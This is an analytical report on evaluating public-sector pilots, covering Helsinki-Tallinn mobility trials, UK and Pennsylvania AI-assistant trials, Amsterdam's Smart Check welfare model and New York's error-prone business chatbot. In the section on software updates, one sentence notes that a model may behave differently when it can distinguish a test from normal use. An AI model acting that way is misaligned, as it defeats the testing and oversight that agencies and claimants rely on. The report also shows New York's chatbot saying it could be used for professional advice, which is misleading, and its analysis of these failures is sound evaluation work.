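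After a year of discussions, the partners decided to hold an open competition instead, as they had for the other pilots. Tallinn's project staff and ITL Digital Lab drafted one over the summer of 2018, but the city's procurement experts rejected it. Outside architecture, Tallinn had almost no experience of competitions judged on anything other than price. Lember and colleagues describe a loop that fits this case, in which procurement routines limit an organisation's capabilities, and those capabilities in turn limit which procedures it will use. The experts may have had good legal reasons to reject the draft, but a city that has never run such a competition has no staff who know how to run one safely.

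The Estonian Road Administration dropped the other pilot, on traffic technology for Tallinn's ring road, because it did not fit the agency's investment plans. The agency decided to pursue the idea outside the project, and the truck pilot covered part of it. According to ITL's *FinEst Smart Mobility*, the project still produced a plan for using new traffic technology on the ring road.

### Do open trials produce more public value?

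Soe concludes that "open" trials, represented by the truck and traffic pilots, did better than the "traditional" approach, represented by the park-and-ride project. He rates the open trials high on service quality and social outcomes, and medium to high on trust. He rates the traditional approach medium on the first two and low to medium on trust.

These scores are Soe's own judgements, based on project meetings and documents. He reports no survey of travellers, no measurement of emissions and no rule for telling "high" from "medium". The park-and-ride service never opened, so nobody could have observed the quality he rated "medium". Its failure is also weak evidence about traditional purchasing, since the final obstacle arose when Tallinn tried to switch to an open competition.

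Soe's sorting of the pilots is also doubtful. He counts the truck pilot as an open partnership, yet the cities bought it through the ordinary open procedure. Vantaa bought the shared taxi through an innovation partnership, but Soe places it "somewhere between" the two approaches and leaves it out of the comparison. If he had sorted the pilots by procurement procedure, the shared taxi, which had the weakest recorded demand, would have counted against innovation partnerships.

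Soe acknowledges that it was too early to evaluate the pilots and that most attracted fewer users than their organisers wanted. He adds that use does not grow in a straight line, which is fair, because a queueing app becomes more useful as more drivers join. But he still concludes that cities working in this way can improve the design of mobility services, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and create trust. Soe and Drechsler had reached the same conclusion in a joint paper that first appeared in 2017, before either the truck app or the shared taxi had started, so it cannot have been based on evidence from the pilots.

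Soe was also close to the project. In his thesis, he thanks colleagues at ITL Digital Lab and lists FinEst Smart Mobility among his sources of funding. The project also supported the 2020 paper, and by then he was directing a smart city centre at Tallinn University of Technology. The centre later financed four large pilots with budgets of €1.2–1.5 million each, according to the university. His closeness to the project gave him access to details that an outsider might have missed, and he published the disappointing figures, but it also gave him an interest in the model's success. His thesis mentions a review of 84 papers on digital government, which found that about half presented the author's own product or model.

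A fairer test would assign some of a group of similar needs to a trial first and the rest to an ordinary tender, then compare the services a few years later. Nobody did this in Helsinki and Tallinn. The mini-pilots led to larger pilots, but Soe reports no full purchase after those, so the project did not complete the sequence that the model describes. He also does not trace any requirement in the later tenders to a lesson from a mini-pilot, although shaping those requirements is the main reason for holding a trial before a purchase.

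Some of the project's most practical results were unplanned. Helsinki public transport tickets went on sale aboard ferries on two lines, and Estonia began to adopt Finland's open-source journey planner. Both results came from cooperation between the partners, so they are benefits of a joint project, though not necessarily of trials.

### When low demand is a useful result

Defenders of the model can reply that the taxi pilot was a useful trial even though the service failed. Vantaa's idea was plausible, since a survey had shown that some Estonians flew from Helsinki Airport. In 12 weeks the city learned that hardly anyone used the service. If it had signed a five-year contract based on the survey, it would have learned the same thing at far greater expense.

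This reply is right in principle and is the best argument for the model. Whether it holds for these pilots depends partly on why people stayed away. Interreg Central Baltic records only that demand was low. The brochure attributes this to late and narrow marketing, too few drivers and the lack of a combined ticket for taxi and public transport. Vantaa should drop the service if passengers didn't want it, but a better-run version might succeed if they had never heard of it or couldn't get a taxi. The pilot's results don't show which explanation is correct, so they gave the city a reason not to buy this version but little guidance on whether to try another.

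The saving also depends on whether the city would otherwise have made a bad purchase. The EU paid for most of this project, and without that money the cities might have bought nothing. The trials also cost more than the €480,000 budgeted for the four tenders, which was about a quarter of the project's total. The rest covered preparation and coordination, along with separate work such as a transport plan for the Tallinn region, so the full cost of the trials lies somewhere between €480,000 and the project total.

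There is also a risk that a trial will be counted as a success whatever its result, because high use can be taken as evidence of a good product and low use as evidence that the trial prevented a mistake. The buyer can avoid this by deciding beforehand what it will do in response to each result. Vantaa could have written, for example, that it would end the service if fewer than 200 passengers travelled between the harbour and the airport in three months, provided that a taxi had been available for nine out of ten requests. The phase targets in an innovation partnership are well suited to such a rule, although the law lets the buyer continue even when a partner misses them. Soe reports no target for the number of users in any of the pilots. Helsinki has continued to use the method, and Forum Virium Helsinki's *Five examples of how the Agile piloting model has been adopted* describes how the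 city's later agile piloting programme has spread to other cities, such as Stavanger.

### From trucks to benefit claims

Most of the harbour software provided information, such as ferry arrival times and traffic forecasts, without making decisions about people or affecting their rights. The truck queue came closest to an automated decision system because it gave drivers their places in line, but drivers could ignore the app and drive to the port as before. If the port made the app compulsory, drivers without a suitable phone could miss their ferries, and someone would have to explain why one truck went ahead of another.

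People who depend on a benefit cannot opt out as easily as the drivers at the harbour, so low use means something different. Drivers who ignored the app lost little, and their lack of interest was useful information. Low take-up of a benefit such as Universal Credit may instead mean that people who need help are missing out. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a claimant whose payment is £20 too low may never find out, whereas a truck driver knows when he has missed a ferry.

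Services that involve professional judgement bring other difficulties. Leväsluoto, Hyytinen and Toivonen interviewed people involved in an experiment with child and family services in a medium-sized Finnish city. The city introduced a common service plan and a digital platform so that different professions could work together and families could have more say. Everyone at the harbour could agree that shorter queues would be good, but the staff in this experiment never got a clear idea of what it was for, and the city stopped it early.

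Specifying only outcomes is the hardest part of the model to transfer. A driver cares little whether software or a new parking area shortens the queue, but in a benefits office the law often prescribes the method as well as the result. An agency that asked bidders to recover more overpaid benefit, and left the method to them, could easily receive a bid that proposes income averaging. It could prevent this by making the legal method a minimum requirement, which bidders cannot negotiate away. They would then compete on what the law leaves open, such as clearer letters, a better way to submit payslips or faster checks by staff.

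## What a pilot can and cannot show

Vantaa learned in only 12 weeks, by counting passengers, that hardly anyone wanted its airport taxi. It is harder for a benefits agency to learn from a pilot whether its system makes wrong decisions, because these may be rare and the people affected may not notice them. If a pilot turns up no wrong decisions, it may have been too small to catch them.

### Five ways to run the test

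An office that wants software to flag claims with possible undeclared income can test the software in five main ways, which differ in how much they affect real claimants.

The safest pilot runs the software on old claims whose outcomes the office already knows. This can rule out a system with little effort, as the 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts should have done for Robodebt. A good result is a much weaker reason to go ahead. If the old decisions were wrong, software that closely agrees with them repeats their mistakes. The office also knows the true outcome only for claims that somebody investigated. If its investigators concentrated on taxi drivers, the files contain little evidence about anyone else.

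Shadow mode tests the software on the files it will receive in use, including those with missing payslips or late tax records. When the software and a caseworker disagree, an experienced reviewer can decide which answer was right without knowing which came from the software. The reviewer should also check some files on which the two agreed, because both may be wrong. But nobody acts on the flags raised in shadow mode, so the office still doesn't know whether caseworkers will question them or just accept them.

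An office can see how people react only when it acts on the flags, as it does in a pilot. In Robodebt's first pilot, for example, letters went unanswered. Results on live cases can also contradict earlier tests on old ones, as happened in Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare model. The simplest pilots compare the new results with those of earlier months, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change. Suppose the average wait for a decision falls from 30 days to 24 after the software arrives. If the wait at similar offices without the software fell from 30 days to 26 over the same months, perhaps because fewer people claimed, the software accounts for about two of the six days. Managers also tend to try something new when a backlog is at its worst, and an exceptional backlog often shrinks anyway.

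Staggered introduction makes such a comparison part of the rollout. Offices start on different dates, and those still waiting show what would have happened without the software. It is better to draw lots for the start dates, because if the keenest managers go first, the comparison partly measures their keenness. The comparison ends when the last office starts, so it cannot measure slow effects. A department that has promised every office a start date will also find it awkward to stop the rollout.

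In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which claims or offices get the software. Only chance separates the two groups, so a difference too large for chance must come from the software. No other design measures the software's effect as clearly. But the result is an average, and a system can speed up most claims while making a few much worse. If a caseworker handles both groups of claims, she may also apply what she learns from the software's flags to claims processed without it, which makes the effect harder to measure. Assigning whole offices by lottery avoids this, but 10 offices with 1,000 claims each provide much less information than 10,000 separate claims, because claims in one office share the same managers and local job market.

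Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, tells evaluators to consider experimental methods first and rule out those that are not feasible or appropriate. A team has to stop changing the software before an experiment, or it will measure a mixture of versions. The Treasury's 2026 evaluation handbook allows for earlier changes by treating "test and learn" as a way to adapt a scheme before the full assessment, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*.

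### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 decisions from a pilot and find no errors. If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of getting *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 cases the bound is 0.3%, because if the true error rate were any higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time.

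For a service that makes 500,000 decisions a year, 0.3% means up to 1,500 wrong decisions. The real number may be zero, but the pilot's results are consistent with either figure. Reviewers would need to check 30,000 cases without finding an error to lower the bound to 50 wrong decisions a year.

The pilot shows even less about small groups. A group that makes up 5% of claimants supplies only 50 of the 1,000 pilot cases, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 6%. At that rate, 1,500 of the group's 25,000 decisions that year would be wrong. All 1,500 errors could therefore fall on this group, and the pilot would still have about a 5% chance of showing no errors.

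Even these figures hold only if the reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch half, the bound doubles to 3,000 wrong decisions a year. The figures also depend on the pilot cases being a random sample of the full caseload. Universal Credit took the simplest claims first, so handling those without errors would have been weak evidence that it could handle a claim from a family with rent to pay.

Random sampling can also miss a rare situation that the software always gets wrong. If one claimant in 2,000 has a foreign pension and the software always misreads it, 250 people a year would get a wrong decision, yet a random pilot of 1,000 people has a 61% chance of including none of them. A tester who thought to make up a few claims with foreign pensions could find the fault in an afternoon. An office needs both kinds of test, because made-up claims reveal only the faults that somebody thought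 of and cannot show how common errors are.

Comparing two groups takes still more cases. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in one group and 15% in another. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. With 50 per group, the chance of detecting the difference drops to about 12%. A pilot that small would usually find no significant difference, even though one group is wrongly flagged 50% more often than the other.

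If the second group makes up 5% of claimants, a random sample would need 13,600 people to include 680 of them. If the smaller group has the higher rate, about 8,300 would be enough, because the comparison group is so large. Deliberately including extra people from the small group would reduce the total further. Either way, everyone counted must have made a correct claim, because nobody else can be wrongly flagged, and somebody has to check the files to confirm this.

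### The British Copilot trials

Some of the largest recent government pilots measured how much time office staff thought they had saved. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 British civil servants had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant that drafts text and summarises meetings inside programs such as Word and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes a day, equal to 13 working days a year. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) said the experiment had used a "robust methodology".

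The 26-minute figure came from a survey towards the end of the pilot. Respondents picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The analysts had no comparison group.

Just over a third of the licence holders, 7,115 people, answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures cover different periods, so the real gap may be smaller. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That is surely too low, but the survey cannot show where the true average lies between nine and 26 minutes, even if every respondent estimated correctly.

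The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, evaluated its own 1,000 licences and reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. The department asked them all to keep a diary for one week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, and volunteers were about twice as likely to return one as the randomly chosen staff.

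The department then made two corrections. If someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was there, it counted the time as lost instead of saved. For some tasks this made an enormous difference:

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
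| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction for extra tasks may be too large, since work that people do only because a tool makes it easy can still be worth doing. But the uncorrected figures are clearly too high, because they include an hour and a half saved on a discarded picture.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. They finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5.

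Each of these comparisons involved only two or three people in each group, so one weak spreadsheet user could have produced the Excel result. The department concludes that the observed tasks followed similar trends to the diaries, so bias in the diaries was small. Its results don't support this, since the two methods disagreed on both data analysis and slides.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This finding drew the most attention to Copilot's limits, but it also needs caution. The department collected little data on productivity and heard from only six colleagues without Copilot, so it remains unclear whether the time savings made staff more productive.

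The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the best design of the three, because it compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It asked both groups about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Users reported spending 10 minutes a day less on these tasks than their colleagues did. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health hardly changed the gap, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes, which became the headline figure.

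The department explains that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. This is plausible, and the department chose its method before it collected the data, so it did not simply pick the larger number. But it asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months, when a good experience could have changed how they remembered it. The estimate is fragile because this one question nearly doubles it.

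The meaning of the 19 minutes is also unclear. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes a day and average 19, so the headline figure appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. The estimates add up to 155 minutes, or about a third of a working day. Not everyone does all eight tasks, but savings close to that size should show in how much work a department completes.

### Pennsylvania's pilot and its expansion

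Pennsylvania reported much larger time savings from a much smaller group. Between March 2024 and March 2025, 175 volunteers in 14 state agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's assistant. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), 136 of them gave feedback. In a final survey, participants estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and that it saved them 95 minutes a day.

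For that to be true, they must have done in 35 minutes a day what would otherwise have taken 130. That is plausible for someone summarising a long policy, but less plausible as a daily average across a varied group. One participant who used ChatGPT for legal research found that its answers were "almost never correct" and that it cited cases that did not exist. The state acknowledges that its volunteers did not represent the workforce and that their experience cannot predict everyone else's.

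Some results were easier to check because they could be counted. Staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 IT policies, totaling more than 500 pages, into 34. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026) reports that Governor Josh Shapiro also said the pilot had helped cut the time needed to bring in a new employee by 30 days. But neither result comes with a comparison that would separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of managers deciding to cut paperwork.

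By April 2026, more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI tools. The Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* attributes the decision to expand their use to "the success of the pilot." Most of these employees use tools that cost the state nothing extra, while 721 have ChatGPT Enterprise at $25 a month each, or about $216,000 a year in total. The pilot cost $108,000, including training and support (Spotlight PA, 2025), or about $620 per participant.

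Each licence cost $25 a month, so the state hardly needed precise evidence of the time saved. If an hour of staff time costs $40, a licence pays for itself once its user saves 38 minutes a month. The estimate of 95 minutes a day could be fifty times too high and the state would still break even, provided that staff used the time well and the tool's mistakes cost little.

The pilot was also a sensible way to find problems. In *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that an organisation that discovers inaccuracies only after every employee has the tool may already have wrong information in circulation. Pennsylvania learned about invented legal cases from a small group of people who were checking for them.

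### From saved minutes to better services

None of these pilots measured whether the public got a better service. Saving employees time helps applicants only if the employees spend that time on something that benefits applicants and the faster work is as good as before.

A caseworker might draft a letter in five minutes instead of 15. But if one letter in 20 now contains a mistake that takes three hours to correct, the corrections average nine minutes per letter, which is nearly the whole saving. A survey of caseworkers would still show ten minutes saved per letter, because someone else, such as a call handler, an appeals officer or the applicant, would probably spend those three hours.

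The British trials had this problem. The Government Digital Service could not establish how staff had spent the time they saved. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade told interviewers that they did more strategic work, while others went on training courses or took a walk at lunchtime. Such gains matter to staff, and neurodiverse employees were especially likely to recommend Copilot to colleagues, but they don't speed up the processing of benefit claims.

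Respondents also had a stake in the result. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% of users were "extremely interested" in keeping their licences, which the evaluators acknowledge may have influenced the answers.

Better measures for a benefits office would be the days from claim to payment and the share of decisions changed on appeal. Each needs a figure from before the pilot, which neither department's evaluation had. Wil Arndt, who advises Canadian governments, reports in OXD's *Your AI pilot might finally tell you how your service performs* that few services have clear measures at the step where AI would be used. Arndt's company sells this kind of advice and he gives no figures, but his account fits the British experience.

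Counts of activity don't show whether a service has improved. Since October 2025, Pennsylvania's Department of Human Services has scanned nearly 400,000 uploaded documents with AI and flagged about 30% for faults such as blurring. This use is promising because applicants can retake a photograph at once instead of waiting for a caseworker to ask. But the count doesn't show how many flags were right, or whether anyone received a benefit sooner. The state also reports that its unemployment benefits chatbot now handles about 65% more customers without help from staff. That number may include people who gave up without getting an answer.

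### What changes after a pilot

Even a well-measured pilot covers only one group of staff using one version of the software on one set of cases. A wider rollout includes people who did not volunteer. The Department for Business and Trade tried to allow for this by giving out some Copilot licences at random, and found no difference in satisfaction between volunteers and the others. This is reassuring, but only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff returned diaries, and those who disliked Copilot may have been the least willing to fill one in.

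Users also usually get less support after a pilot. Pennsylvania's 175 participants could attend weekly "office hours" and workshops led by OpenAI, and researchers regularly asked how they were getting on. This attention may have encouraged them to keep trying when ChatGPT gave a poor answer. The state cannot easily do the same for thousands of people, so it now relies on required training. The cross-government trial left support to each department, and users' experience varied between departments, which is probably closer to what happens in a full rollout.

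The mix of cases can also change after a pilot. Suppose that software makes mistakes in 1% of claims from employees and 5% of claims from the self-employed. If the self-employed make up 5% of claims in the pilot, the overall error rate is 1.2%. If a recession then raises their share to 20%, the same software will have an error rate of 1.8%. For a service that makes 500,000 decisions a year, that is 9,000 errors instead of 6,000. An office can anticipate this increase only if it tracks errors separately for each type of claim.

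The supplier often changes the software as well. Microsoft added new features to Copilot and renamed part of it during the cross-government trial, and some departments struggled to keep up. Pennsylvania's report notes that updates addressing some of its users' complaints were not available for the whole pilot. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so Copilot's poor work in Excel at that time is weak evidence about what a department can buy today.

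An update that halves the overall error rate can still hurt some people, because the remaining errors may fall on claims that the old version handled correctly. A run of 1,000 cases without an error therefore applies only to the version tested. A buyer can ask the supplier for notice of each update, run the new version on a fixed set of old cases, and have staff examine every answer that changed.

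All such checks depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as in normal use. It may behave differently if it can distinguish the two, so an office also needs to keep checking a sample of live decisions.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Repeating a pilot after every update would take too long, so a buyer may look instead at benchmarks, standard tasks used to score and compare AI models. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI will perform in public services, especially for agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent in a benefits office might collect a claimant's records, check them against the rules and draft a decision.

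In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) say that a useful benchmark should use realistic public sector tasks, link them into a whole process, and report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. They examined about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all these criteria. Only 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, and a single paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks covered a linked process specific to the public sector, in fields such as courts, logistics and climate finance.

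Errors accumulate when tasks are linked. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time looks excellent on a benchmark that tests each step separately. But if a claim has to pass through five such steps and the errors are independent, only about 90% of claims come out right.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to sort the papers and checked it against human judgements on a sample of 54. They argue that the model is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark because it generally accepted more papers than the human readers did. It did so for realism and linked tasks, but it accepted only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 24% for the human readers, so it may have missed a few relevant ones. The main conclusion still holds because almost no benchmark of any kind reported both cost and fairness.

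An office can fill part of this gap with its own old claims, if the law allows it. It can run whole claims from application to decision, add awkward cases such as the foreign pension, and record the cost and the errors for each group of claimants. To compare wrongful flags between two groups, the office would still need about 680 correct claims from each, but it could collect them over several years and reuse them after every update without putting claimants at risk.

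## Two city trials: Amsterdam's welfare model and New York's chatbot

In 2023 two cities began using automated systems that they called pilots. Amsterdam's system selected welfare applications for investigation, and the city dropped it within months because of the results. New York's chatbot answered questions from business owners and stayed online for almost two and a half years, including 22 months after journalists found that its answers included advice to break the law.

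### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during an investigation. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a predictive model that would replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

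Officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Amsterdam therefore opened its work to outsiders. The fullest technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review's article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), follows the people involved.

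The model used 15 variables, such as the applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. They chose a type of model that let staff see how each variable affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff's labels were partly subjective, so the model could pick up the staff's prejudices. More than half of the training files were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on mostly suspicious files is likely to score ordinary ones too high.

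### What the city meant by "fair"

Whether a model is fair depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
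| Share of people with nothing wrong that the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears to treat non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except the share of flags that are wrong, which is higher for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It considered the share of flags that are wrong to be more a measure of efficiency than of harm.

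This choice has a weakness, because the whole group includes people whose applications did need investigating. In these data, about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, it would have met the city's goal exactly. But among applicants with nothing wrong, it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch (14 ÷ 40) and 26% of the Dutch (14 ÷ 53).

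When groups differ in this way, no model that makes such mistakes can be equal on all four measures. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it argues that narrowing one gap always widens another. It is also unclear how much the groups really differed, because the figures depend on the judgement of the same investigators whose prejudices the city was worried about.

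### Testing and reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

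To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training file counted. Suppose the files cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators had found problems in 45 of the Western files and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each non-Western file with a problem counts as 0.875 of a file and each one without a problem as 1.19, the non-Western problem rate falls from 60% to 52.5%. Counting Western files with problems for more, and those without for less, raises the Western rate to the same level. The model is then less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

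After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that the reweighting made this worse. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

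### The people who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. After three meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The council also objected to age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

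Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. There are too many such combinations to test them all.

The elected city council first heard about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Nobody who had objected by then had the power to stop the pilot.

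### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the exact dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias also changed direction:

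| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The training files probably explain the excess flags, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

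The city's own summary is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its method and the underlying counts, which the city had supplied. But the city may be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative gap of 22%, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect the difference reliably.

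It is also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, which made a comparison impossible. These accounts may both be true because, according to the register, an employee reviewed applications only after the model had flagged them. This review is a safeguard for applicants, but it doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

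Shadow mode would have avoided this problem. Caseworkers would still have made the selection while experts re-examined a sample, so the city could have discovered the extra flags and the changed bias without investigating anyone because of the model.

### The decision to stop

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024.

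The city estimated the cost at €500,000, mostly for its own staff, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. This comes to about €330 per application in the pilot. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents instead.

Amsterdam then went back to selection by caseworkers, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases too.

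### New York's open-ended test

New York's chatbot went live in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a new portal for city services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of official information for businesses. The city called it a pilot and a beta product, but anyone could use it and it had no end date, so it was in effect a full launch.

Journalists tested it about five months later. The investigation, republished as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), first appeared in March 2024. The Markup, a news outlet that covers technology, and Rosalind Black, a housing lawyer who repeated its tests, got answers like these:

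| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, apart from some small buildings where the owner lives |
| May a landlord lock a tenant out? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, although tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |

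The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. A reporter once got the correct answer to a question about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. A tester who asked only once might have got the right answer and missed the error, so testing a chatbot means asking each question many times.

Nobody knows how many people acted on the false answers. New York said it deleted most data within 30 days, so it would have struggled to find the landlords who had received bad advice. Amsterdam had a file on every applicant in its pilot and could trace each mistake to the applicant it affected.

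### How the city responded

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that had started badly and improved. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city also changed its notice to tell visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

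The new notice undermined the purpose of the chatbot, which the city had introduced to help owners learn about regulations and avoid fines. If a café owner has to look up every answer on the official website, the chatbot saves her little time.

Some answers improved. When the property website Brick Underground asked again about vouchers on 11 April 2024, the chatbot this time replied that it didn't know. That is safer than a wrong answer, but a landlord would still have to find the rule elsewhere. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business matters to government services generally, although it had not solved the original problems.

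The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. It gave a detailed answer to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not to one about a "kid 5 year old". Such faults probably affect people with limited English the most.

The technology office, which ran the chatbot, replied that the chatbot's answers were more than 95% accurate and that about 2.25% of them drew negative feedback. The Comptroller disputed both figures. The office had left some questions out of the total, and including them lowered the accuracy for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%, depending on the week. The auditors' own figure for negative feedback was 71%.

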